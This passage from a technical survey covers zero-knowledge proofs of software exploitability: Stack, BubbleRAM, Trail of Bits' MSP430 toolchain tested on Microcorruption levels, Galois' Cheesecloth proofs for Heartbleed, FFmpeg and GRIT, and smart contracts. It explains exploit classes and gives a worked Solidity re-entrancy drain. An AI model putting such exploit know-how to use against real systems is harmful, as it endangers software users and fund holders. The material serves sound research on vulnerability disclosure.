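| Earlier garbled-circuit method | 500 | 645.9 MB | 13.9 s |
| Stack | 4 | 1.54 MB | 0.11 s |
| Stack | 1,000 | 1.60 MB | 4.95 s |

Going from 4 snippets to 1,000 increased Stack's data by only 4%, but the proof took about 46 times as long because both parties still had to garble every snippet. The 1,000-snippet test used 250 copies of each of four snippets because the researchers had to add the bug checks by hand.

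The proof also shows only that some input breaks a snippet. The rest of the program might never pass that input to the snippet, and a vendor could reasonably answer that an earlier check blocks the attack.

Mac'n'Cheese applies the same idea to much larger circuits. With eight alternatives of about a billion gates each, Baum and colleagues needed only 75 more bytes than with one, but the time rose from 139 seconds to 1,254. *Batchman and Robin* (Yang, Heath and colleagues, 2024) describes a later system that reduces the computation as well.

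### BubbleRAM: a processor inside the proof

Stack needs a circuit for each piece of code. In *A 2.1 KHz Zero-Knowledge Processor with BubbleRAM*, Heath and Kolesnikov (2020) instead built a simple processor that runs a program in zero knowledge, so the amount of work depends mainly on how many steps the program takes. The processor runs at 2.1 kHz, or about 2,100 cycles per second, so a million cycles take about eight minutes. The 2014 system of Ben-Sasson and colleagues ran about ten steps per second, though it used a different processor design and produced short, non-interactive proofs.

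BubbleRAM is the processor's memory. The verifier must not learn which cell the program uses, because the pattern of accesses could reveal the exploit. Stack hides the position by scanning all n cells of the array at every access. Heath and Kolesnikov report in *PrORAM* that BubbleRAM needs ½(log₂ n)² oblivious transfers per access, while PrORAM, their later design, needs 2 log₂ n. For a memory of 65,536 cells, that is 128 transfers with BubbleRAM and 32 with PrORAM.

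With partial DARPA funding, Heath, Yang and colleagues made the processor about 5.5 times as fast and added a compiler for standard C (*Zero knowledge for everything and everyone*, 2021). They proved that there were bugs in versions of two ordinary Linux programs, the text editor sed and the compression tool gzip. The processor reached 11 kHz on a fast local network, so a million cycles took about a minute and a half. An ordinary 3 GHz processor is about 270,000 times as fast.

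## Proving exploits against compiled programs on a real processor

Trail of Bits built a toolchain that proves statements about a compiled program, or binary, running on a circuit model of the MSP430, a commercial processor. It worked with binaries because a vendor can dismiss a proof about source code by saying that the flaw does no harm in the program customers run. Green and colleagues described the toolchain in full in 2023.

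### Why a bug in source code is a weaker claim

Many compilers prevent the kind of out-of-bounds memory access that Heath and Kolesnikov proved in their circuit-board snippet. An exploit also depends on details that the source code doesn't specify. If `name` and `admin` in the toy lock were separate variables, the compiler could place them far apart, and the ninth letter might be written somewhere harmless.

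The processor also affects which attacks a proof can cover. Heath and colleagues proved bugs in sed and gzip on a processor that keeps instructions and data in separate memories. Many attacks write machine code into a data area and make the processor run it, which is impossible on that design. The MSP430 keeps instructions and data in one memory, so a proof can cover such attacks. Working from the binary also helps when the vendor does not publish its source code.

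*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for ordinary, non-secret tests. It defines a proof of vulnerability as showing a violation of a security property in isolation, and a proof of exploitability as showing that an attacker gains a capability on a deployed system. A bug that reads one byte too many may be enough for the first kind of proof but useless for the second. The MSP430 proofs fall between the two because they show a real capability, but only on a model of the device.

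### From a binary to a proof circuit

The toolchain has four parts:

1. **Processor model.** The researchers wrote a circuit that checks one step of the MSP430 in Verilog, a language for designing hardware. They compile it to logic gates once and reuse it in every proof.
2. **Emulator.** The prover runs the binary on software that imitates the chip, with the exploit as input, and records the execution trace until the attack succeeds.
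3. **Assembler.** This program joins one copy of the processor circuit for each step, and adds the memory and permutation checks.
4. **Reverie.** The proof system takes the circuit as the statement and the trace as the witness, and produces a proof file.

*Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* reports that a standard hardware-design tool took 24 hours and 160 GB of memory to assemble a circuit for 7,000 steps. The tool spent that time searching for simplifications that the researchers knew did not exist. Their own assembler took six minutes and 20 GB.

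The MSP430 has only 27 instructions, but they are awkward to model. A single instruction can occupy three memory cells, read two more, add their values and write the result back, so the circuit allows for six memory accesses at every step. Each step uses 10,691 AND gates, of which 7,247 model the processor, 1,164 check memory and 2,280 check the permutation.

Programs also need system calls to request services such as reading input or generating a random number. The chip has none built in, so the researchers copied the ones that the Microcorruption hacking game adds to it. During a call, the circuit freezes the processor's registers and takes as many steps as it needs to carry out the request. The prover must load all secret input before the program starts.

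### Removing the logarithm

The routing network of Ben-Sasson and colleagues, which checks that the time-ordered and sorted tables contain the same memory accesses, grows in proportion to T log T. Green and colleagues replaced it with a check that grows in proportion to T. Write each memory access as a number, so that the two tables become lists A and B with ℓ entries each. Once the prover has committed to both lists, the verifier chooses a random number x, and the circuit tests whether

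> (A₁ − x)(A₂ − x)…(A_ℓ − x) = (B₁ − x)(B₂ − x)…(B_ℓ − x).

The order of multiplication doesn't change the product, so honest lists always pass. If A is 3, 8, 5 and x is 10, the product is (−7)(−2)(−5) = −70, and the list 5, 3, 8 gives the same result. If the prover changes the 8 to a 9, the product becomes −35. In arithmetic modulo a large prime, two lists with different contents give the same product for fewer than ℓ values of x, so their products will almost certainly differ for a random x.

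Multiplying large numbers takes many logic gates in a circuit. Reverie can convert bits into 64-bit numbers partway through a proof, which reduces each memory access to 380 AND gates and two multiplications.

The soundness argument has a gap. The implementation calculates modulo 2⁶⁴, which is not prime. Requiring x to be odd does not in general preserve the guarantee, although Green and colleagues argue that it does. An odd entry minus an odd x is even, and 64 even factors multiply to zero modulo 2⁶⁴. Any two lists with at least 64 odd entries each would therefore pass, whatever else they contained. The shortest run in the paper has more than 14,000 entries. Unless the encoding of the entries prevents this, a prover could lie about what the program read from memory. Using a large prime modulus would close the gap.

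### Reverie and "MPC in the head"

Multi-party computation, or MPC, lets several people calculate a result from private inputs without showing each other the inputs. They could count votes this way, for example. In "MPC in the head", one prover imagines all the players, in what Trail of Bits' *Reverie* (2020) compares to sock-puppet theatre. Reverie uses a version by Katz, Kolesnikov and Wang (2018), in *Improved Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge with Applications to Post-Quantum Signatures*. One round works as follows:

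1. The prover splits each secret bit into random pieces, one for each imaginary player. Nobody can recover the bit without all the pieces.
2. The prover acts out the players' joint calculation of the proof circuit and records each player's view, meaning its pieces and messages.
3. The prover commits to every view, which is like sealing each one in an envelope.
4. The verifier picks one player at random, and the prover opens the envelopes of all the others.
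5. The verifier checks that these players followed the rules, that their messages match and that the result is "true".

The verifier learns nothing about the secret because one piece of every bit stays sealed. A prover without a valid witness can get the result "true" only if at least one player breaks the rules of the calculation. With 64 players, this cheating goes undetected only if the verifier leaves that player's envelope sealed, which has a probability of 1/64. Over 22 rounds, the probability falls to 1/64²², or 2⁻¹³².

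The players also need prepared random numbers to calculate AND gates, and a dishonest prover could prepare them wrongly. To guard against this, the prover commits to more sets of these numbers than it needs, and the verifier inspects a random selection (Scholl and Baum, 2024, *The MPC-in-the-head paradigm*). With 64 players, the prover can prepare 842 sets, open 820 for inspection and use the other 22. A dishonest prover then succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

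Reverie's verifier only makes random choices and keeps no secret key, unlike the verifier in Mac'n'Cheese. The Fiat-Shamir method can therefore replace the verifier and produce a file that anyone can check. A file suits researchers who do not want strangers connecting to the computer that holds their exploit. Reverie also needs no trusted setup.

Reverie's drawback is that its proofs are large. It took 8 seconds to prove 511 rounds of a hash function and produced a 114 MB proof. Ligero, an earlier system, took 400 seconds and produced a 1.5 MB proof, though it ran on a single thread while Reverie had 32 processor cores. The verifier can check a Reverie proof while downloading it, so it doesn't have to hold the whole file in memory.

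### What each predicate shows

Green and colleagues discuss three predicates in particular:

| Predicate | What it shows | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| The program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, reaches a value the verifier chose | The attacker can redirect the program and probably run any code | No |
| A forbidden system call runs | The attacker can do a specific thing, such as unlock a door or switch off a security camera | Yes |
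| The call GETEUID, which asks whose privileges the program has, returns 0 | The attacker has become the administrator | No |

In the program counter test, the verifier has to choose the address, because otherwise the prover could name one that the program reaches anyway. The administrator test needs a model of an operating system with user accounts, which the researchers left for future work.

### The Microcorruption tests

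The payments company Square made the game Microcorruption with the security firm Matasano, and Quigley announced it for Square in *Capture The Flag*. Players get a debugger and attack the software of a lock that has an MSP430 processor, with a new flaw at each level. Every level ends with a call to UNLOCK, so Green and colleagues used the same predicate for every level, that at least one step of the run calls UNLOCK. They published measurements for nine levels, taken on a machine with 32 cores and 256 GB of memory.

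| Level | Attack | Steps | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Password stored in the binary | 2,392 | 22 s | 7 s | 295 MB |
| Hanoi | Buffer overflow | 6,199 | 25 s | 18 s | 322 MB |
| Cusco | Buffer overflow | 5,178 | 21 s | 15 s | 269 MB |
| Montevideo | Code injection | 6,676 | 28 s | 20 s | 358 MB |
| Johannesburg | Bypass of an overflow detector | 6,311 | 26 s | 19 s | 332 MB |
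| Santa Cruz | Code injection | 12,835 | 754 s | 39 s | 680 MB |
| Addis Ababa | Input misused as a formatting template | 5,360 | 23 s | 17 s | 296 MB |
| Novosibirsk | Input misused as a formatting template | 19,833 | 89 s | 63 s | 1,100 MB |
| Vladivostok | Bypass of address randomisation | 50,823 | 454 s | 152 s | 6,048 MB |

Like the attack on the toy lock, the Addis Ababa attack overwrites the memory that records whether the password was correct. In New Orleans, the password is in the binary, so a verifier could find the witness by reading the program.

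The paper's headline figures are 216 instructions per second and 119 KB per instruction. For an exploit of 50,000 steps, they give

> 50,000 ÷ 216 ≈ 231 seconds, and 50,000 × 119 KB ≈ 5.95 GB.

Vladivostok is almost exactly 50,000 steps long. Its proof size fits the estimate, but proving took nearly twice as long as estimated, at about 112 steps per second. Six of the other levels ran at 223 to 248 steps per second and needed only 52 to 55 KB per step. At those rates, a 50,000-step proof would take under four minutes and less than 3 GB. Santa Cruz ran at only 17 steps per second. A realistic estimate for 50,000 steps is therefore four to eight minutes and 3 to 6 GB, with some risk of a much slower run. Green and colleagues consider such proving times and proof sizes insignificant compared with the work of developing an exploit and negotiating its disclosure.

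In 2021 the toolchain proved only 30.5 steps per second. The team was already building a circuit for the 80386, an early 32-bit x86 processor. x86 has about 3,000 instructions, but most programs use only a few hundred, and Trail of Bits had planned to model only those a given program needs. The work led to *shol'va*, an open-source tool that records the execution of x86 Linux programs one instruction at a time and turns the traces into circuits in SIEVE's common format.

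### Limits of the method

A predicate can test only what the processor model contains, which rules out some well-known hardware attacks. Spectre and Meltdown exploit the way a fast processor executes instructions before it knows whether they should run, and Rowhammer flips bits in memory chips by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The model includes neither behaviour. Green and colleagues play down this limitation because they knew of no documented use of such attacks in the wild. They say that a proof guarantees that an exploit the method does cover will work on hardware, but this holds only if the circuit matches the chip and the modelled system calls match the device. The tests could not show that the system calls match a real device's, because they came from a game.

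In a non-interactive proof, the prover can also get around defences that rely on a little randomness, such as the chip's 16-bit address randomisation, by grinding, which means trying values on the emulator until one suits the exploit.

The toolchain offers an interactive version to prevent this. The prover first loads the whole exploit, and the verifier then supplies a random seed from which the circuit derives every random number in the run. An exploit that works for only one of the 65,536 values would then succeed in one session out of 65,536 on average. A non-interactive proof is still useful if the real device lets an attacker keep trying until a lucky value comes up.

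A carelessly chosen predicate can also undermine a proof about a compiled program. If the program always runs with administrator privileges, GETEUID returns 0 for every input, so proving that it returned 0 doesn't show that the prover has an exploit.

### Disclosure and exploit markets

Green and colleagues suggest three ways to use the proofs:

- **An existing bounty.** The researcher submits a proof, and the sponsor checks it and puts the reward in escrow. The researcher receives the money after handing over the exploit.
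- **A developer who will not pay.** The researcher posts the proof publicly. Users may then leave the product, which puts pressure on the developer to offer a bounty and fix the flaw.
- **Abandoned software or devices that cannot be updated.** The proof warns users, and those who cannot switch could pool money to pay the researcher for a patch.

Escrow brings back the trusted intermediary that contingent payments had tried to eliminate. The second plan comes close to a threat, since the researcher can ask for money before posting. Green and colleagues reply that the proofs do not meaningfully increase anyone's power to blackmail.

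Criminals could use the same tools to sell exploits. Green and colleagues answer that a proof does not help anyone find a flaw or attack a system, and only makes exploit markets "more trustworthy and more easily monitored". The first claim is convincing, but the answer does not address how a more trustworthy market could attract more buyers and give people more reason to look for exploits to sell. Fear of fraud limits what a buyer will pay a stranger, and Juels and colleagues had already shown how criminals could use zero-knowledge proofs to trade without trusting each other. Green and colleagues also do not explain how the proofs would make the market easier to monitor.

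## Proving memory errors and data leaks in large C programs

The longest exploit that Green and colleagues proved ran for about 51,000 processor steps. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, takes 25 million steps to demonstrate from the start of the program. Galois built Cheesecloth to handle programs of that size. Its co-designer Eran Tromer, of Columbia University, had also worked on TinyRAM.

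Cheesecloth starts from source code, which lets its compiler find long stretches of a run that need no proof. It can also express statements about memory errors and data leaks that would be awkward to check on a model of a commercial chip. But the claim it proves is weaker than a claim about a binary, because it concerns the source code as compiled for an imaginary processor with a special memory allocator.

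### From C to a proof circuit

Cheesecloth accepts programs in C, C++ and Rust. Cuéllar and colleagues describe a pipeline with four stages:

1. An ordinary compiler translates the source code into LLVM, an intermediate language that many compilers use on the way to machine code.
2. Cheesecloth's own compiler translates the LLVM code into instructions for MicroRAM, a simplified processor modelled on TinyRAM.
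3. The prover runs the program on the secret input twice. The first run collects hints that the circuit will need, such as where each block of memory should go, and the second uses the hints and records the execution trace.
4. A generator writes the proof circuit that checks the trace, in SIEVE's common format or another standard one.

The prover and the verifier each perform every stage except the third, and they should get the same circuit. Neither uses the secret input to build it.

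MicroRAM has 27 basic instructions and 64-bit registers. It has no instructions for fractional numbers, so programs must handle that arithmetic in software. MicroRAM places a program's input directly in memory, which avoids the many steps that TinyRAM programs spend copying input from a tape. It can also address single bytes, which C programs need for handling text. Like the processor of Heath and colleagues, MicroRAM keeps instructions and data in separate memories, so Cheesecloth cannot prove an attack that injects machine code.

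A real program also needs an operating system and a standard library. Cheesecloth uses Picolibc, a C library for small devices, and lets the prover publicly change how system calls behave. For OpenSSL, the researchers changed `read`, the call that fetches data from the network. Their version records everything the server receives during the attack on an ordinary computer, then plays the recording back from secret memory on MicroRAM.

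Cheesecloth does not support C++ exceptions, a mechanism for handling errors. It replaces the code that handles them with a trap that marks the run as invalid. Cheesecloth can therefore still work on a large program that contains unsupported features, if the prover is willing to reveal that the exploit does not use them.

### Encoding a memory error

Tools such as Valgrind find memory errors by monitoring every memory access as a program runs. Putting such a monitor into a proof circuit would take far too much computation. Cheesecloth instead marks memory as valid or invalid and turns on the vulnerability flag if the program accesses an invalid location. At the start, only the program's global variables are valid. The function `malloc`, which reserves a block of memory, makes that block valid, and `free`, which releases it, makes it invalid again.

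This covers four kinds of error: accessing memory that the program never set up, reading or writing past the end of a block, using a block after freeing it, and freeing a block twice. To catch double frees, `free` first reads a word from the block, which is invalid if the program has already freed that block.

A real error can still go unnoticed. A write past the end of one block may land in another valid block, and a freed block may become valid again if `malloc` reuses it too soon. To catch these errors, Cheesecloth lets the prover decide where `malloc` places each block, since one run with the error is enough to prove the statement. The prover can leave a gap after the block that overflows, or avoid reusing a freed block.

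This freedom would also let a dishonest prover invent errors. If two blocks overlapped, for example, the program could free one and legitimately keep using the other, but the circuit would record a use of freed memory. Cheesecloth prevents this by dividing the address space in advance into 64 pools of 2⁵⁸ bytes each. Pool *i* contains only regions of 2^*i* bytes, and each region starts at a multiple of its size.

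A request for 15 bytes needs a region of at least 23 bytes, because the region must also hold an 8-byte word for record-keeping. The smallest region that fits has 32 bytes and belongs to pool 5. To check the prover's choice, `malloc` reads the pool number from the first six bits of the 64-bit address, then confirms that 32 is at least 23 and that the address is a multiple of 32. The pool number and the alignment together ensure that two different regions can never overlap.

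The prover might instead hand out the same region twice. The extra word prevents this. When the program reserves a region, `malloc` writes to that word and makes it invalid. Reserving the region again without a `free` in between would invalidate the word a second time, which sets the flag for an invalid run, and the verifier rejects the proof.

Tracking the validity of every location would still be slow. But the prover already knows where the error will occur, so the prover commits to one secret address at the start of the run. `malloc` and `free` then track only whether that address is valid, and they take constant time for any region that doesn't contain it. A prover who picks the wrong address gains nothing, because the circuit then doesn't detect the error.

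The toy lock shows that satisfying this predicate is far from proving an exploit. Suppose the program keeps `name` and `admin` together in a 12-byte block from `malloc`. Nine letters open the door, but they and the closing zero byte all fit inside the block, so Cheesecloth detects no error. Forty letters would run past the whole 32-byte region into memory the program never reserved. Cheesecloth could prove that error, but the proof would not show whether the door opens.

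Someone still has to judge how serious a proved memory error is. Shakevsky and colleagues point out that a test may need high privileges to reach the error, and that defences elsewhere in the system may stop an attacker from exploiting it. Cheesecloth currently checks only memory from `malloc`, although Cuéllar and colleagues say the same ideas would work for the stack, where C programs keep most local variables.

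### Encoding a leak

A program leaks data if two runs that differ only in their private inputs can produce different public outputs. For example, if a server's reply to a stranger depends on whether Alice's password is "rose" or "lily", the reply reveals something about the password.

Security tools usually look for leaks in a single run by labelling sensitive data and passing the label on to everything computed from it. This method errs on the side of caution, as an example from Cuéllar and colleagues shows:

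```c
bool always_true(bool secret) {
    if (secret) return secret;
    else return !secret;
}
```

The function returns "true" whatever the secret is, so it leaks nothing. Many tools would still label the result as sensitive, because the program computes it from `secret`. Such a false alarm is a nuisance for a programmer, but it would make a proof of exploit unsound, because a prover could use it to "prove" a leak in a program that has none. The labels used in the proof can therefore miss some real leaks, but they must not mark a result as sensitive when it reveals nothing about the secret.

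Cheesecloth gives every register and every byte of memory one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⊥ | No user's private data has influenced this value |
| ℓ₀ | This value certainly belongs to user 0 |
| ℓ₁ | This value certainly belongs to user 1 |
| ⊤ | Unknown |

Copying a value keeps its label. The result of any other calculation on labelled data is labelled ⊤, because it may or may not still depend on the data. Once the program branches on sensitive data, or stores something at an address that depends on it, every value it assigns afterwards is also labelled ⊤. In `always_true`, the program branches on the secret, so the result is labelled ⊤ and no proof of a leak is possible.

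The labels have an order, with ⊥ at the bottom, ⊤ at the top, and ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ side by side between them. When the program sends a byte with label ℓ over a connection with label ℓ_c, Cheesecloth records a leak if

> ℓ ≠ ⊤ and ℓ ⋢ ℓ_c,

where ⋢ means "is not at or below". In other words, the byte certainly belongs to somebody, and that person is not the one receiving it. A byte labelled ℓ₀ on user 1's connection is a leak. A byte labelled ⊤ never is.

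The method misses many real leaks. For example, if a program added zero to each byte of a password before sending it, the labels would turn to ⊤ even though the password was sent unchanged. Proving such a leak would require a better labelling rule or a different method.

The direct way to prove a leak is to prove two complete runs that differ only in the private data. For Heartbleed, Cuéllar and colleagues report that using the labels instead made the circuit 30.6% smaller. The two-run circuit was therefore about 1.44 times as large. The ratio is less than two presumably because the labels themselves need gates.

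Cuéllar and colleagues argue that Trail of Bits' method could not prove Heartbleed, because its predicates describe the processor's state in a single run, while a leak is defined by comparing two runs. This is true of the current MSP430 model. But Cheesecloth also checks a single run, after adding labels to the processor's state, and another processor model could in principle add such labels too.

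### Making the circuit smaller

Leaving steps out of the proof saves the most work. Cheesecloth's compiler finds the longest opening stretch of the program that does not depend on secret input. Both parties know the program and any public inputs, such as its configuration settings, so they can run this stretch openly, take a snapshot of the registers and memory, and start the proof from there. For OpenSSL, this reduced the number of steps to prove from 25 million to 1.3 million. At the speed of the published test, proving all 25 million would have taken about 19 days instead of one.

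The compiler stops at the first operation on secret data, even if much of the later work uses only public data. FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting and playing video, first splits a secret GIF file into packets, then sets up its decoder from public settings, and then decodes the packets. The researchers had to divide the program by hand so that the compiler could handle the decoder setup separately.

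A general circuit for one execution step has to support every MicroRAM instruction, since the verifier must not learn which one the program executed. An earlier system called vRAM made its circuits much smaller by including only the circuitry for the instruction that each step used, but this revealed the whole sequence of instructions and so could lead an expert directly to the flaw.

Cheesecloth's compromise is the "public-PC segment", where PC stands for program counter. The compiler builds a separate circuit for a basic block, which is a run of instructions that always execute one after another. Everyone can see which block the circuit belongs to. A switching network carries the processor's state from one segment to the next, and only the prover knows its settings, so the verifier can't tell which circuits the program used or in what order.

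The compiler must set the number of copies of each segment without using the exploit. It estimates this number from the program's structure and a fixed limit on loops. If there are too few copies, the run falls back on general step circuits, which can execute any part of the program but are less efficient.

Cheesecloth also reduces the number of memory checks. Few programs access memory at every step, so several neighbouring steps can share one memory port, the part of the circuit that records an access. If two accesses fall in the same group of steps, Cheesecloth inserts idle steps to push the later one into the next group.

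Cuéllar and colleagues measured the effect of these two techniques by turning each one off. Public-PC segments saved 41% of the gates for the image converter GRIT, 10% for FFmpeg and 6% for OpenSSL. Sharing each port between two steps saved only 2% to 3%. The segments help less in long runs, and the researchers think better estimates of the number of copies would improve this.

### GRIT, FFmpeg and Heartbleed

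GRIT, the Game Boy Advance converter from the 2021 demonstration, treats 24-bit images as having no colour palette, so it reserves no space for one. But it still copies as many palette entries as the image's header specifies. The researchers made an image with 12,288 bytes of pixels and 12 bytes of palette, so GRIT writes 12 bytes too many. On Linux, these bytes damage the memory allocator's records and the program stops with an error. The proof therefore establishes a real flaw, but nobody showed that this file could do more than crash the program.

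The FFmpeg flaw was in a function that copies part of a GIF image from one block of memory to another. The function used the height given in the file, without checking it, to calculate where the block ended, so a crafted GIF could make it write outside the block. FFmpeg is part of Chrome, Firefox and VLC, and similar flaws in it have let attackers run their own code. Here, too, the statement proved covers only the out-of-bounds access.

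Heartbleed is a flaw in OpenSSL's handling of "heartbeat" messages, which one computer sends to check that another is still responding. The sender supplies some data and its length, and the server sends the data back. Vulnerable versions did not check the length, so a request that contained five bytes but claimed 500 would get back those five and the next 495 bytes of the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

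In the Cheesecloth test, a user logs in with a public request, and the modified server labels the password as that user's data. A heartbeat request then arrives on another connection. This request is secret, and the published statement does not mention heartbeats. The server copies the password into its reply, and the copy keeps its label. A byte known to belong to the first user therefore goes out on someone else's connection, and the circuit records a leak.

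The researchers used a machine with 128 processor cores and 2 TB of memory, although Cheesecloth needed much less than that. They used the proof system Diet Mac'n'Cheese, a version of the interactive protocol from Galois and Aarhus. The last column is calculated from the published steps and times.

| Program | Instructions in program | Steps proved | Gates | Time | Data exchanged | Steps per second |
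|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 3,000 | 5,000 | 324 million | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB | 31 |
| FFmpeg | 24,000 | 79,000 | 8.4 billion | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB | 19 |
| OpenSSL | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 159.7 billion | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB | 15 |

Each gate took about half a microsecond in all three cases, which is within the 1-microsecond target for SIEVE's second phase. Longer runs process fewer steps per second because they need more gates per step. OpenSSL needs about 123,000, compared with about 65,000 for GRIT. Most of that difference comes from the public-PC segments. Without them, the three programs would need between 110,000 and 131,000 gates per step. The MSP430 circuit needs about 10,700, but it models a 16-bit chip and does not check for memory errors or leaks.

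A January 2023 preprint by Cuéllar and colleagues gives different figures for the same cases: 26.7 million gates and 3 minutes 40 seconds for GRIT, 672.7 million gates and 1 hour 22 minutes for FFmpeg, and about 17 billion gates, 36 hours 45 minutes and 460 GB for OpenSSL. The gate counts are not comparable with the later ones because the preprint's circuits used multiplications of large numbers, while the later circuits used logic gates. The later circuits have roughly ten times as many gates but ran faster. The text of the published paper still gives about 37 hours and 460 GB for the OpenSSL proof, which contradicts the paper's table.

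The times in the table also leave out compiling the program and writing out the circuit, covering only the exchange between prover and verifier. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *USENIX'23 Artifact Appendix*, warn anyone repeating the experiments to expect hours for GRIT and FFmpeg and days for OpenSSL, and to set aside 592 GB of disk space. Their instructions start the prover and the verifier on the same computer. Over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, sending 203 GB would alone take about four and a half hours.

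### Faster proofs by 2024

By the end of SIEVE, the proofs were about ten times as fast as in the first runs that Galois reports. The dates of those first runs differ, however, and the OpenSSL proof took little more than half as long as the GRIT proof to reach this speedup.

| Program | First reported run | Published paper, 2023 | March 2024 | Speed-up since first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 17 min (October 2020) | 2 min 42 s | 1 min 33 s | 11 times |
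| FFmpeg | 1 h 47 min (April 2021) | 1 h 10 min | 10 min 29 s | 10 times |
| OpenSSL | 2 days 23 h (April 2022) | 23 h 41 min | 7 h 45 min | 9 times |

Galois does not say whether the early and late runs used the same hardware, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods rather than faster machines. Even so, 7 hours 45 minutes is not long to check a flaw as serious as Heartbleed, and a vendor who doubted the report could run the check overnight.

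### The work that people did

All three proofs required manual work. For GRIT, the researchers built the malicious image. For FFmpeg, they made a GIF by hand, wrote a small program to call the video decoder, and divided the code into phases. OpenSSL needed the most preparation. The researchers adapted an exploit from the original disclosure, changed how the server reads from the network, and wrote the scenario in which one user's password reaches another.

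Cuéllar and colleagues also added labels to two OpenSSL functions. The login function labels each byte of a password with the user's connection, and the function that sends data checks each byte's label against the connection it is being sent over. Both parties must agree on these changes. The researchers wanted a verifier who knows only what data the program handles to be able to confirm that the labels are right, and the changes must not point to the flaw. Labelling passwords and outgoing data meets both conditions, since a verifier doesn't need to have heard of Heartbleed to agree that one user's password should not go to another.

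The researchers did all this for flaws that were already public and had widely deployed fixes. They knew where each flaw was and could choose a convenient test. Someone who had found a new flaw would have to do the same work while making sure that the choice of test, the division of the code and the labels did not reveal the flaw.

The verifier also has to trust a great deal of software. The Cheesecloth team wrote about 34,000 lines, including 19,000 for the MicroRAM compiler and 10,000 for the circuit generator, and the pipeline also relies on the compiler Clang and Picolibc. A mistake in any of these could introduce a flaw that the original program does not have. The code is public, but Cuéllar and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to review and suggest formally verifying the pipeline as future work.

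They think the proofs could help when a vendor does not respond. Researchers then often turn to a coordinator, a trusted organisation that confirms the flaw and negotiates with the vendor. With a proof, the coordinator could confirm the flaw without receiving the input that triggers it. A proof could also let the researcher and the vendor agree on how serious the flaw is, and so on the reward, before the vendor sees the flaw. The proof can be interactive in both cases, because both parties can be online at the same time.

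### Protocol attacks and endless loops

An extended version of the paper appeared in *ACM Transactions on Privacy and Security* in 2025. It also covers a cryptographic flaw in Secure Scuttlebutt, a protocol for social networks without a central server, and a denial-of-service flaw in OpenSSL. The Scuttlebutt attack requires exchanging messages over a network, whereas a single malicious file was enough for GRIT and FFmpeg.

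The OpenSSL flaw is an infinite loop. According to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2022-017* (2022), an attacker could send a specially crafted certificate that made a function for calculating square roots run forever, so the program stopped responding. The OpenSSL project disclosed the flaw on March 15, 2022.

An execution trace is a poor way to prove that a program runs forever, because the program might stop at the step after the trace ends. Proof that it runs for an impractically long time would be enough for a vendor, but the trace would still be far too long. In Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth*, the engineer James Parker gives the example of 10 trillion cycles, which he says would take tens or even hundreds of years to verify. His estimate is optimistic. If the Heartbleed proof of March 2024 still covered 1.3 million steps, it ran at about 47 steps per second, and at that rate 10 trillion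 would take nearly 7,000 years.

Some accounts of the 2025 article say that Cheesecloth proved a run of 10 trillion cycles, which would be several million times as long as the Heartbleed run. According to Parker, Cheesecloth uses symbolic execution instead of checking the steps one by one. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols that stand for many possible values, which condenses the program's behaviour into a form short enough to prove.

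For example, suppose a program keeps adding 2 to a number until the number is even. Adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number, so the loop never ends if the number starts odd. The prover then needs a secret input that makes the number odd when the loop begins, and a proof that adding 2 keeps it odd. The work required for the proof no longer depends on how long the program runs.

Proofs of this kind need a system that can check both logical reasoning and program execution in zero knowledge. Several members of the Cheesecloth team worked on such a system, *ZKSMT* (2024), which is listed on Eran Tromer's *Publications* page. It is a virtual machine for proving, in zero knowledge, the kinds of theorem that automated logic solvers handle.

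## Smart contracts and bug bounties without a trusted referee

On Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs called smart contracts, each contract has its own address, balance and storage. Anyone can call a contract's functions by sending a transaction, and contracts can call each other. A mistake in the code may let a stranger take all of a contract's money in seconds, and correcting a contract after its release is often slow or impossible.

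Smart contracts suit proofs of exploit unusually well because their code and data are public. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh, 2025) explains that every computer on the network runs the same transactions in the same order and gets the same result. By contrast, the teams that worked on the MSP430 chip and on large C programs had to model system calls and network traffic, and a vendor could object that the model didn't match the product. The harm to a smart contract is also often easy to define, because money that should have stayed in the contract has left it. It is harder to define when an attack manipulates a vote or a market price.

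### From a public state to a stolen balance

Ethereum's state lists every account with its balance, code and storage. The list is stored as a tree in which each node contains the hashes of the nodes below it. The hash of the top node, called the state root, acts as a fingerprint of the whole list. To prove that a contract held 3 ether (Ethereum's currency) at a certain time, a prover supplies the nodes on the path from the root to that account, and anyone can check the hashes along the path.

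Let σ₀ be the state with public root S, and let δ be Ethereum's rule for updating the state after a transaction. The statement is:

> I know transactions t₁, …, tₙ such that σᵢ = δ(σᵢ₋₁, tᵢ) for each i from 1 to n, and V(σ₀, σₙ) is true.

The witness consists of the transactions and the code of any contract that the attacker uses to carry them out.

Suppose a contract acts as a simple bank. It records each customer's deposit and has this function for withdrawing it:

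```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = deposits[msg.sender];
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
    deposits[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

Here `msg.sender` is whoever called the function. The bank looks up the caller's deposit, sends the money, checks that the payment succeeded and only then sets the deposit to zero. But if the caller is another contract, receiving the money runs that contract's code. An attacker can write code that calls `withdraw` again while the bank's records still show the full deposit. Programmers call this a re-entrancy bug.

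Alice has 3 ether in the bank. The attacker's contract deposits 1 ether, which brings the bank's balance to 4, and then calls `withdraw`:

| Call to `withdraw` | Attacker's recorded deposit | Bank's balance after payment | Attacker's balance after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The attacker's contract then stops, and the four unfinished calls each set its deposit to zero. The attacker put in 1 ether and took out 4, all in one transaction.

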